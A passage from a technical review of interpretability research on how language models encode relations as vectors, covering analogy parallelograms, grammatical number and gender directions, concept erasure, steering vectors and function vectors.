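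No fixed set of offsets can reproduce all of the judgments. Participants gave "angry is to smile" and "exhausted is to run" a similarity of 4.76 out of 7 when they saw the angry pair first, but only 2.36 when they saw the exhausted pair first. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. Of 500 such comparisons, 75 differed significantly by order, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Participants also rated nurse and patient as similar to mother and baby (5.55), and mother and baby as similar to frog and tadpole (6.35), but not nurse and patient as similar to frog and tadpole (2.45). Mother and baby are related in at least two ways, caring and growing up, but one vector per word gives them only one offset. Peterson and colleagues point out that vectors that change with context might avoid this problem, and hidden states do change with context.

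Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelograms Strike Back*, gave the same analogies to six language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had people rate the models' answers alongside the human ones. For five of the six models, raters scored the model's answers higher on average, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. To complete "novice is to inexperience as child is to", the models tended to answer "immaturity", while people gave looser answers such as "youth". The models' lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, so it came mainly from the many weak, less common answers people gave.

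Similarity to the third word again better predicted the answers people and models produced, but it did not predict well which answers people liked. The models' advantage was larger where their answers fitted the parallelogram in GloVe better than the human answers did, and slightly smaller where their answers were closer to the third word. Liu and colleagues conclude that people recognise good parallelograms more reliably than they produce them. When they trained the GloVe vectors further to fit parallelograms, the vectors also predicted both the answers and the ratings better.

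Liu and colleagues then asked whether the language models' own hidden states contain these parallelograms. For each analogy, they computed the cosine between the offsets b − a and d − c, and tested how well it predicted the human rating:

| Source of the vectors | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.033 |

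The figures for the four language models combine results from every fourth layer, with each word fed to the model on its own. If 0.193 is read as a standardised coefficient, analogies that fit one standard deviation better get ratings about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Even GloVe therefore explains only a small part of the ratings, but it does at least twice as well as any of the much larger models.

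### Do the two studies conflict?

Feucht and colleagues found parallelograms in the middle layers and Liu and colleagues mostly did not, but these findings conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues tested only raw hidden states, which also did rather poorly in Llama 2. The large improvement there came from the filter, which Liu and colleagues didn't use.

The studies also test different relations. Word arithmetic has traditionally worked well for capitals, family words and word forms, while Liu and colleagues' ratings cover twenty looser relations, such as cause and effect or an object and its parts. The looser relations probably lower the scores, but they can't explain why GloVe did better than the language models, because all of them were tested on the same analogies. Interference from irrelevant information is a better explanation for that gap. GloVe learns only from which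 words occur near each other, so its vectors are less likely to store how a word is spelled or which token might come next.

Other explanations are possible. Combining many layers can hide one that works well, whereas Feucht and colleagues could look for the best layer for each relation. Cosines can also be low because a few entries with very large values dominate the calculation, even if those entries are unrelated to spelling. Predicting a graded rating is also harder than identifying which of a few dozen words is nearest.

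The obvious next experiment is to apply a concept lens to the hidden states that Liu and colleagues used and predict the same ratings again. If the coefficients rose to GloVe's level, that would confirm the structure was there but hard to see. If they stayed low, the success with capitals would seem limited to a few tidy relations. For now, Liu and colleagues' results justify their cautious conclusion that models may produce good analogies without parallelograms directly visible in their hidden states, but the results don't rule out parallelograms in the directions that particular heads read.

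### Context moves each word differently

Liu and colleagues also took the hidden states from the complete analogy, as in "king is to queen as man is to woman", and these predicted the ratings even less well. This counts against the idea that context would select the right sense of each pair. But the model can attend to all the earlier words when it processes "woman", and to none of the others when it processes "king". The offsets therefore include what the sentence has added at each position as well as the difference between the words.

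Putting the same prefix before every word seems to solve this. If the prefix added one vector c to every word, it would cancel out:

(h(b) + c) − (h(a) + c) = h(b) − h(a)

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether context works this way. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and in five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving w." A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of the five sentences minus its hidden state in the neutral one. Unlike an offset between two words, a displacement compares the same word in two contexts.

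The displacements differed a great deal from word to word. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report details, the direction that best captures this variation accounted for only 7–15% of it. The researchers conclude that no single vector can describe what a context does.

That is true, but the percentage measures variation around the average displacement, not the size of the average itself. We can judge that size from another of their measurements, the mean squared angle between a displacement and the central direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, compared with about 2.47 if the displacements pointed in all directions equally. Taking square roots, a typical displacement lies about 38 to 50 degrees from the centre, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. So context pushes words in a common direction, but each word also moves in its own way.

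Much of this individual movement is systematic. Concrete words stayed closer to the common direction than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, though both correlations were modest, at most about 0.4 in size. Hu and colleagues also used movements in one model to predict movements in another. To estimate a new word's displacement in Llama 3.1 8B, they found which words moved similarly to it in Qwen2.5 7B and used those words' displacements in Llama. The estimates were better than chance even after the researchers subtracted the average displacement.

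The effect of a fixed prefix thus doesn't fully cancel when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. If context moves word a by m(a) and word b by m(b), the offset changes by m(b) − m(a). This is harmless if the change is the same for every pair, for example because all countries move one way and all capitals another. Hu and colleagues didn't study word pairs, so it is unknown how often that happens. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the prefix depended on the relation. Without a prefix, accuracy on currencies dropped sharply, but accuracy on the capitals of well-known countries rose slightly. Offsets between abstract words may change less consistently, since context moves these words in more varied directions. Liu and colleagues' analogies contain many abstract words, such as "inexperience" and "gullibility".

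## Does the model use gender and number directions when it writes?

To test whether a number or gender direction affects what a language model writes, researchers change the model's hidden state along that direction. They then check whether it still writes "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject, or "she" rather than "he" in a sentence about Jane, where "she" is usually right. They use these choices because they are easy to measure.

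### Adding, removing and swapping

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points from singular to plural. The dot product h · v then gives the component of a hidden state h along v. The simplest intervention, adding αv, changes every hidden state by the same amount. Another option is to subtract a multiple of the component that h already has:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1 this removes the component, and with α = 2 it reflects h to the opposite side of zero. Experimenters can also replace the component with that of a hidden state k from another sentence:

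h′ = h + (k · v − h · v)v

Suppose singular nouns have a component of 1 along the number direction and plural nouns have a component of 5. Swapping turns 1 into 5 and 5 into 1, both values that real text produces. Reflecting turns them into −1 and −5, so both nouns end up on the singular side. Reflection reverses number only if singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. Adding 4 makes the singular noun plural but also moves the plural noun to 9, where no real noun lies.

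Removing all information about number should leave a model choosing the right verb about half the time, while reversing it should make the model nearly always choose the wrong one. Reversal is more convincing evidence that the model uses the number direction, because many kinds of damage could reduce a model to guessing.

### Swapping number between two sentences

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used swaps to test grammatical number in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models from 2024. To find candidate directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's embedding table. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large set.

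They then took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". They swapped the strength of one feature on that noun and measured how far the model's preference for singular or plural verbs moved towards its preference in the other sentence. The measure covers hundreds of verbs, because a single pair such as "is" and "are" could also reflect tense. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the swap accounts for the whole difference. These are the scores for the strongest feature in each model:

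| Model | Verb's position | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | After a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | After "in the park" or similar | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Right after the noun | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After "in the park" or similar | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right after the noun | 0.88 | 0.96 |

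Both models use a plural direction already present in the embedding table. In Llama, this direction accounts for nearly the whole effect when the verb comes right after the noun, but only a third to two thirds of it when other words come between them. An autoencoder feature's direction may differ from the average singular-to-plural offset, so these scores don't directly test the plural vector of Reif and colleagues.

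In the much smaller Pythia 70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight plural features for the sentences with relative clauses. One was strongest on words for people ("women", "children") and another on words for objects ("lamps", "trucks"). The eight scores for making a plural singular add up to 3.6, so the features must overlap a great deal, and finding eight of them is not strong evidence against a single plural direction. The researchers also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several.

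Nearly all the number features in the three embedding tables were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. Offsets couldn't have shown this, because "dogs" minus "dog" is the same vector whether the plural adds something or the singular adds its opposite. The asymmetry in the swaps is less consistent. Making a plural singular was easier in Gemma and Pythia, but making a singular plural was easier with Llama's main feature.

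An experiment on Pythia also shows that adding vectors can mislead researchers about which features a model uses. When researchers set one feature in the fifth layer to a high value at the end of sentences like "The men that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In unmodified sentences, however, the feature's strength depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, while the next verb has to agree with "men". The model therefore doesn't use this feature to make the verb agree with the main subject, even though adding it changes the verb. Swapping the feature's value between "man" and "men" sentences would have avoided the mistake, since the value hardly differs between them.

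### One number direction for English and Spanish

The model has to carry the noun's number to the position where it predicts the verb. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced this step in Gemma 2B by copying parts of the computation from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, and vice versa. Attention head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both English and Spanish. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated clearly along one direction p, the direction in which they varied most.

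A single neuron in the same layer's feedforward block responds to this signal. Its dot product with the head's output is positive for plural subjects, which makes the neuron promote "are" and "were", and negative for singular ones, which makes it promote "is", "has" and "was". Neurons in later layers have similar effects, including one that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

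The researchers then computed p from English sentences only and added it to the head's output a at the last position of Spanish sentences:

a′ = a ± αp

Adding p changed the preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" dropped out of the ten most likely next words and the plural forms "son" and "eran" entered, while words such as "de" and "en" stayed. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure at a head in layer 19 weakened the model's preference for both singular and plural subjects but fully reversed it only for plural ones.

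This is good evidence for a shared direction, because a vector that only promoted English plural verbs wouldn't be expected to favour "son" over "es". English and Spanish are rather similar, though. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) covered 29 languages and five families of models. The models used similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar ones for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't. The heads used for English were most like those of the first group in the third person singular, where English verbs do change. But Gidi and colleagues swapped the whole output of each head, so their results don't show that these languages share one direction within that output.

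In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) intervened on single directions in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They again used sparse autoencoders, and chose one feature each for number, gender and tense. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the intended property of the translation and rarely changed the others. But for some concepts one feature was often not enough, they had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and large values sometimes produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on their probes had much less effect on what the model wrote.

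### Reversing number in BERT

The most complete reversal was in BERT, an older model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "is" or "are".

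They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects, took the probe's weights as a direction b₁, removed that direction and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave up to eight perpendicular directions, and they changed all of them at once:

h′ = h − α[(h · b₁)b₁ + … + (h · b₈)b₈]

Without the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. With the intervention applied to every position at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. Results were similar for 25 other BERT models trained from different starting values. These figures use α = 5, which reverses each component and makes it four times as large, so the hidden states may be quite unlike any that BERT normally produces. Smaller values of α had similar but weaker effects.

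BERT stores number information in different places depending on the sentence. In the example above, only "author" shows that the verb must be singular, and changing the hidden state at that word alone in the early layers made nearly every answer wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also reveals the number. Changing the hidden state at "author", or at both "author" and "admires", had no effect on this sentence, so BERT had evidently spread the information to other positions as well.

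In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from the subject no longer worked anywhere in the sentence. When Hao and Linzen instead trained the probes at the position of the missing verb, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the experimenter trained the probes at the wrong position.

They also checked for side effects by applying the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's predictions of those words did not get worse, whereas changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53. This suggests that the eight directions are specific to number. However, the hidden states of those words may have only small components along the eight directions, in which case the intervention would barely have changed them.

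### Gender, pronouns and occupations

The closest test of the gender offset itself uses a model that reads both images and text. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) computed a gender direction in Qwen2-VL-7B by subtracting the average vector of male words from the average vector of female words. The researchers removed this direction from an image's hidden states at layer 16, then had the model choose between a male and a female answer. Female answers became less common for all four occupations tested, with twenty images each. Adding the direction made female answers more common, and a random change of the same size had neither effect. So a direction computed from words affects how the model describes a picture, which is hard to explain if the direction only reflects how those words are used in text.

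In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied GPT-2 Small, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. They split the matrices of each attention head and feedforward block into separate directions, and found some that consistently favour "he" or "she", with a strength that depends on the context. By changing that strength, they reversed the model's choice of pronoun every time. They picked these directions for their effect on the scores of "he" and "she", so it isn't surprising that changing their strength affects the pronoun. It is more informative that accuracy on the pronoun task fell only from 77% to 75% when they masked out about 97% of all the directions.

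Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, work backwards from the output. Suppose that an attention head adds L h to the residual stream, where h is the hidden state at a name and L is the head's combined matrix. If we ignore the later layers and treat the attention weights as fixed, its contribution to log(P(she)/P(he)) is proportional to

(u(she) − u(he)) · L h = f · h, where f = Lᵀ(u(she) − u(he))

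The vector f gives the part of h that this head uses to choose the pronoun. Like a probe, f is a readout, but it comes from the model's weights and needs no labelled examples. One can repeat the step to trace a path through several heads, using a linear approximation for any feedforward block on the path.

In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a 2021 model from EleutherAI, the vectors for "she" versus "he" and for "her" versus "him" had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 in four important heads. Dunefsky and Cohan then replaced the pronouns with occupations, subtracting "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" from "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary". Along one path, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the pronoun vector. This may be partly because both vectors pass back through the same two early heads, whose matrices could bring even unrelated vectors closer together.

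Two results that don't depend on that cosine also suggest that GPT-Neo uses much the same information about a name to choose a pronoun and to guess an occupation. In 600 prompts containing names, the dot product of the name's hidden state with the occupation vector explained 88% of the variation in the model's preference for stereotypically female jobs. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, the dot product with that vector was highest for names such as "Rita" and "Catherine" and lowest mostly for words such as "husband" and "brother". Dunefsky and Cohan point out that removing this shared information to reduce stereotypes would probably also make the model worse at choosing pronouns.

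Newer models also have a gender direction, but it predicts their stereotypes less well. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, computed one from nine word pairs in each of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that used only a name's component along this direction guessed the name's usual gender with 75.2% accuracy, against 75.5% for one that used the whole vector. In OLMo 7B, the component alone did better, at 80.6% against 76.6%, presumably because the whole-vector classifier has thousands of inputs and overfits the roughly 330 training names. The component rose when the text mentioned a nurse and fell when it mentioned a comedian. But it correlated only weakly with the models' bias when they guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so An and colleagues advise against relying on it to detect bias.

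### Can removing one direction remove gender?

Attempts to remove gender began with word2vec. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues took the main direction g of the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". They then removed it from words that shouldn't depend on gender, such as "nurse":

h′ = h − (h · g)g

After the gender direction g is removed, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", provided that those two words differ only along g. But "nurse" can still be close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that these remaining similarities are enough to recover much of the stereotype. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender before the removal and used an algorithm to sort the altered vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original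 leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

An obvious reply is to keep removing directions until no linear probe works. This is the repeated procedure that Hao and Linzen used on BERT, called iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The invented vectors for man, woman, king and queen from the start of this report show why one round may not be enough. A probe with weights (3, −1, 0) separated the male words from the female ones. Removing that direction changes the four vectors as follows:

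| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1.5, 0) |
| king | (2.2, 0.9, 3) | (0.49, 1.47, 3) |
| woman | (2, −1, 0) | (−0.1, −0.3, 0) |
| queen | (2.1, −1.2, 2.8) | (−0.15, −0.45, 2.8) |

The old probe now gives every word a score of 0, but a new one can still classify words by whether the second entry is positive. The man-to-woman offset keeps 95% of its length because the old probe's weights pointed in a rather different direction from the offset. Each further round removes another dimension, along with anything else the model stores there, and we can't know in advance how many rounds it will take.

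LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one calculation. It relies on the fact that a linear probe's average score over a group of words equals its score for the group's average vector. If male and female words have the same average vector, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Under the usual loss functions for training probes, no linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the vector.

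LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by squared distance. Let δ be the female average minus the male average, μ the average of all the vectors, and M the inverse of their covariance matrix. For two groups, the formula is

h′ = h − [δᵀM(h − μ) / (δᵀMδ)] δ

If half of the words are female, the female average is μ + δ/2. The fraction is then 1/2, so the formula moves this average to μ, and it moves the male average there too. For matched word pairs, δ is the average offset. LEACE therefore removes a component along the offset, and the readout Mδ determines how much. Unlike the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, LEACE gives an equivalent result in any coordinate system, because the effects of a coordinate change on δ and M cancel out.

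Equal averages don't rule out other differences. Suppose the male words lie at −1 and 1 on some axis and the female words at −3 and 3. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. The feedforward blocks are nonlinear, so they could in principle separate the groups in a similar way. LEACE's guarantee also covers only the hidden states it edits. In the BERT sentences with two cues, erasing number at the subject alone would leave it available elsewhere, and a later layer could restore it.

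### Why the same vector works on some inputs and not on others

Even when an added vector changes the output on average, it can fail on particular inputs. One reason is that the output probabilities differ between inputs before the vector is added. If the vector raises log(P(are)/P(is)) by 3, the model switches from favoring "is" to favoring "are" in a sentence where this value was −2, but not in one where it was −5. Another reason is that the average offset may not suit every input.

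In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how reliably adding a vector changes the behaviour of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vector for each behaviour was the average difference between hidden states for answers that show it and answers that don't. On some questions, adding the vector did nothing or had the opposite effect. It worked more reliably for behaviours where the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and for those where the two kinds of answers were well separated along the vector.

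Geometry may explain why it matters that offsets agree in direction. Suppose many offsets of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of m, and let v be their average. The component of v along a typical offset is then about m. If m = 0.3, roughly the value for grammatical forms in word2vec, adding v moves a word only 30% of the way along its own offset. Moving it the whole way requires adding v/m, which has length 1/√m, or about 1.8. Most of this longer vector is perpendicular to the word's own offset, and that perpendicular part has a length of about 1.5. If m = 0.9, its length is only 0.33. A stronger intervention can therefore compensate for poor agreement, but it also adds more of the perpendicular part. This may be one reason why large interventions so often damage the text, as they did in the translation experiments and in one of the image models.

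Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly, which no single vector can approximate well. Some of the disagreement could also come from irrelevant differences between the training examples. When Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Each vector may have contained a useful part common to all seven and a part that depended on the wording of the prompt.

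## Do models answer relational questions by adding a vector?

Feucht and colleagues computed Athens − Greece + China themselves, using hidden states saved from Llama 2. The model may get from a country to its capital in some other way. We could say the model itself uses a relation vector if one of its blocks added roughly the same vector to the residual stream for every country.

### From Poland to Warsaw

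Merullo and colleagues looked for such a step in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. They used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It scores the hidden state after each layer against the unembedding table to get a provisional next word.

For the question about Poland's capital, the provisional word was meaningless up to layer 11. It was "Poland" from layer 15 until "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. The model seems to retrieve the country first and then convert it to its capital. Merullo and colleagues found the same sequence for capitalisation and past tenses, and in most of the models they tested, the largest of which was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. The conversion usually came about two thirds of the way through the network.

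When the prompt already contained the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the word "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16, and "Poland" never did. The feedforward blocks also matter much less when the model can copy its answer. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of them from BLOOM and asked it for the colour of an object. Accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to follow a worked example and turn "brown" into "Brown", but it fell by 17% when the model only had to copy "brown".

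The logit lens can make a change look more abrupt than it is. Suppose that "Poland" has a score of 11 and "Warsaw" a score of 10, so that "Poland" is 2.7 times as likely. Raising the score of "Warsaw" by 2 makes it 2.7 times as likely as "Poland", although the hidden state may have changed only a little. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) discusses this problem for a model in which capitals overtook countries at layer 10, where the feedforward block added a component along u(capital) − u(country). But an attention head in layer 9 had already done part of the conversion from country to capital.

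### Moving the update to another country

When GPT-2 Medium turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", the feedforward block at layer 19 adds a vector, o. Merullo and colleagues tested whether o works for other countries by writing prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the natural next word is "China" and nothing suggests capitals. They replaced the output of every feedforward block from about layer 18 to the end with o. They did the same with a vector for capitalising words and one for the past tense, each taken from a single prompt.

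The correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd and ranked first in 21.3% of cases. The capitals of US states rose from 17th to 4th. Regular past tenses rose from 7th to 3rd and irregular ones from 6th to 3rd, but the past tense ranked first in only 7.8% of cases. Capitalised words started at about 5th place and ranked first in 53.5% of cases.

These ranks come from averaging reciprocals (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), which gives first places a lot of weight. An average of 1/3 corresponds to third place, but if 21.3% of the capitals come first, the rest average only about 0.15, which corresponds to about seventh place.

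Even so, 21.3% is impressive for one vector from a prompt about Poland. All the late feedforward blocks had been replaced, so none of them could supply the capital of China, and "Beijing" had to come mostly from adding o to a hidden state that represented China.

However, o may raise all capitals by about the same amount, as an average country-to-capital offset might, without encoding which capital belongs to which country. "Beijing" would then rank first because it was already close to "China". The right capital ranked about 10th on average before o was added, which suggests this explanation. The errors also fit it. In about 37% of the country prompts, the vector had no real effect, and the top word was usually still the country, though occasionally it was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

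*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives more direct evidence that feedforward blocks promote a whole class of answers. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the fifty tokens these blocks promoted most included Niger, Georgia and Haiti, but not France. The blocks promoted many countries by similar amounts whatever the landmark was, so the information that singles out France must come from elsewhere.

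The evidence for a true offset is better for capitalisation, because subtracting the vector reversed its effect and made GPT-2 Medium write lowercase words. On the colour task, the intact model had 41% accuracy. Removing the last third of the feedforward blocks reduced this to 4.5%, and adding the vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead gave 0%.

Replacing a single block did not bring the right answer to the top, though it improved the answer's rank by about the same amount at any layer from 18 on. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model normally moves towards the answer over several layers. That is plausible, but inserting one vector up to six times is still an artificial intervention. To show that the model itself adds a constant vector, one would have to compare what the blocks add for Poland, China and other countries, as Fournier and colleagues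 did with offsets.

The method also worked less well in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. It again had a strong effect on capitalisation, but only weak effects on capital cities and past tenses. GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or the researchers may not have found the best layers for the intervention.

### Does the relation have to be one-to-one?

Merullo and colleagues used the logit lens on six more relations. In three of them, GPT-2 Medium had to name an animal's kind, a person's nationality or a country's official language, and the input word did not appear before the answer. Several inputs can share an answer in each of these three relations. The model still got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right, so it must have another way of finding them.

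The input word did surface for pairs such as "able" and "unable" and for verb forms such as "become" and "becomes", which are one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations. Noun plurals only partly fit this conclusion, because they are also one-to-one but showed the pattern only some of the time. This is surprising because a single plural vector worked so well in Llama 3's embedding table. Evidently, a model can have a good offset in its vocabulary without producing plurals this way.

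The logit lens may also miss some additions. If a model computes the nationality at the position of the person's name, attention can copy the answer to the last position, and the name will never appear there.

### Vectors that start a task

A language model can often infer a relation from a few examples. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it may write "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model compresses the examples into one vector. They ended a list of examples with an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and saved the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. They call this state a task vector. They then ran a new prompt containing only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.

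"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks on LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models. When a task vector derived from examples replaced the examples themselves, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither. The vector could also override examples of another task. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from examples of -ing forms, the model wrote the -ing form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector's task 77–78% of the time.

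Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vector from attention heads. They average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. Then they run the model on a prompt with mismatched examples, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. They select the heads with the largest effects across all tasks, ten out of 448 in GPT-J. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

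Adding the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network improved accuracy on prompts without examples. GPT-J's average over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites added, GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3%.

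### Is a function vector just an offset?

An offset has to take "China" to "Beijing" by addition alone. A function vector might instead trigger a computation in later layers that produces "Beijing". Either could raise accuracy in these experiments.

Hendel and colleagues' method can't distinguish adding a relation vector to a word's vector from combining the two nonlinearly. Their task vector contains nothing about "Corn", so attention in later layers has to bring that word in. If attention adds a copy of the word's vector, the model still computes word plus relation, only in a different order. But the later feedforward blocks could also combine the two nonlinearly.

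Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not offsets, and opposites are their simplest example. If big + v = small and small + v = big, then 2v = 0, so v must be zero. The argument also works without exact equality. Adding v just before the output would change log(P(small)/P(big)) by the same amount in every prompt, apart from the effects of normalisation. If this helps the model answer "small" when asked for the opposite of "big", it must also make the model less likely to answer "big" when asked for the opposite of "small". Function vectors also work for longer cycles. With one vector for "next item", GPT-J went from Sunday to Monday, Monday to Tuesday, December to January, and "z" to "a".

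The layers where the vectors work also differ. A function vector works best in the early and middle layers, and its effect drops sharply to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. An offset should still work near the end, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the output. Merullo and colleagues' vectors do work best in late layers and have little effect in early ones. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which may explain part of this difference, because the same vector then has less effect. But that would more naturally cause a gradual decline than a sharp drop.

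The words that a function vector promotes are a third piece of evidence. Scoring the vector for capitals directly against GPT-J's unembedding table gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But when Todd and colleagues added the vector in a prompt about South Africa, the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, while that of "London" rose by only 1.3. If the vector had passed unchanged to the output, "London" should have gained more. The later layers must therefore have used it to promote words specific to South Africa, though not only the capital, since the beginnings of "Johannesburg" and "Cape Town" gained almost as much.

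Todd and colleagues also built substitute vectors that give nearly the same word probabilities as a function vector when scored against the unembedding table. One version matched only the top 100 words, and the other matched the whole vocabulary. These are the accuracies in GPT-J on prompts without examples:

| Task | Function vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
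| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

They conclude that a function vector contains more than a list of words to promote. The results for the top 100 words clearly support this, but the last column is harder to interpret. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in the vector, so an exact match of the word probabilities would determine the vector almost completely. The losses must therefore come from small mismatches that hardly change the word probabilities but affect the later layers.

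Function vectors sometimes allow arithmetic with tasks instead of words. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues combined three vectors:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted for that task and 32% for ordinary prompting with ten examples. But combining vectors doesn't work reliably. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector succeeded 37% of the time and the extracted one 73%. In GPT-J, a combined vector for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time.

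### What a fixed vector leaves out

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show exactly how examples change the output of an attention head. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight it gives to the examples reduces the weight on the question. If a fraction w remains on the question, the output is

w u′ + b

where u′ is what the head would produce if it ignored the examples, and b is the contribution from the examples. With w = 0.25, the head keeps only a quarter of u′. A fixed vector can supply b, but it can't shrink u′, which depends on the question.

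For a given task, w and b were fairly stable across questions. Xiong and colleagues averaged both and used the averages to adjust the heads' outputs on prompts without examples. Across eight tasks in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, this worked better overall than fixed vectors. Fixed vectors gave much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks such as translation and capitalisation, but failed on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Most relations studied in this field are simple, so leaving out the factor w may matter less for them.

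### The relation or the format of the prompt?

A vector that makes a model write opposites may also encode the language of the prompt or the form of the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by presenting the same relations as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were similar across languages, but the multiple-choice vectors for word to opposite and word to category also resembled one another.

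This is partly expected, because a multiple-choice answer is a letter such as "d", and a vector that produces it can't be the same as one that produces "bland". Changing the language is a fairer test, because the model still has to write a word.

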